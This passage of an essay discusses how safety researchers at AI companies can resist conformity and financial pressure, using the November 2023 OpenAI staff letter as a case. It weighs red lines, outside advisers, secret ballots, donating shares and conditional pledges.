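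The letter did show that very few employees were prepared to go against their colleagues that week, and it probably showed that most wanted OpenAI to survive.

### Precautions and their weaknesses

Based on the bargaining experiment, an easy first step is for a researcher to write down, before deciding, the best reasons for thinking that the lesser-evil argument fails in this case. Someone deciding whether to sign in November 2023 might have listed the chance that Shear could keep enough staff, the harm of removing the directors, and the pending share sale. This may not be enough when a lot is at stake, as the example of the lawyers who stayed overconfident shows.

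A red line works earlier, because people choose it before they know what they will lose by keeping to it. It has to describe an event that somebody else could recognise. A researcher who says "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" can redefine recklessness every year. "I will object in writing if executives release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and resign if they do it again" is much harder to reinterpret. Carlsmith came fairly close to setting a red line when he said that losing the freedom to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave Anthropic. But he remained the judge of whether that had happened, and he did not promise to leave.

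Even a precise red line can fail, since the danger may come in a form nobody predicted, or managers may not tell staff when the event it describes has happened. People can also rewrite their own rules, much as AI companies have weakened their promises to pause. Giving a friend a dated copy of the rules makes this more embarrassing. A milder warning line, at which the person agrees to reconsider the job, can also help, because crossing it is easier to admit.

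Advisers with no stake in the company can partly make up for the researcher's lack of impartiality. But people who understand AI companies well often work for one, used to work for one and still own shares, or depend on donations from people who do. Advisers who are friends of the researcher may also become partisan by taking the researcher's side. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of a mock court in which law students, assigned to one side at random, tended to believe that their side had the better case. The researcher could copy the 1995 experiment by describing both options and asking for a written opinion before revealing which one they prefer. Confidentiality limits what even a good adviser can learn, so the researcher's own account of the facts may still bias the advice.

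Secret ballots deal more directly with the problem Kuran described. Staff could vote anonymously on whether the leader should return and, separately, on whether they trust the leader. The second question would have been especially useful in 2023, when signing seemed to mean yes to both. But in a safety team of a dozen people, colleagues may guess who voted against the leader. Anonymous voters also cannot credibly threaten to resign. Nor does secrecy remove the financial motive, because shareholders gain from a higher share price whether or not anybody knows how they voted.

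Some people try to deal with that motive by giving up their shares. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, though few people can afford to do that. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, and that other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, with the company matching their gifts. It cited an estimate that each co-founder is worth $3.7 billion, so each would still keep about $740 million.

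Employees who intend to give their shares away still have a reason to want the price to rise. Someone who plans to fund malaria treatment or safety research with Anthropic shares can do more good if Anthropic succeeds, and the company's matching gift adds to that. This motive may be harder to resist than greed because it doesn't feel selfish. Selling the shares promptly and donating the cash weakens the motive, but employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company lets them, and they still have their unvested shares.

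Conditional pledges address the fear of acting alone. Ten safety researchers might each be willing to object publicly to a release if at least five others did. In Granovetter's model nobody goes first, so nobody objects. But if each gives a sealed promise to someone they all trust, and that person publishes the names once six have arrived, all ten can speak together. The Anthropic researcher who would probably quit if enough people at rival companies felt the same way could act on that preference through such a pledge.

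A pledge like this might have mattered in November 2023. Some employees may have been willing to stay under Shear if a few hundred others stayed too, but they had no safe way to find one another while the public count of signatures kept rising. It isn't known whether there were enough of them, and organising them within a weekend would have been difficult.

People can also abuse conditional pledges or back out of them. Someone can set the required number of signers so high that the pledge never takes effect, and feel brave without risking anything. Others may withdraw when the names are about to appear and they face losing shares and friendships. If the list leaks early, managers learn who the potential dissenters are before enough people have signed to protect them. A leader's allies can use the same method to organise a mass threat to leave, so it helps safety staff only if enough of them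 privately want the same thing.
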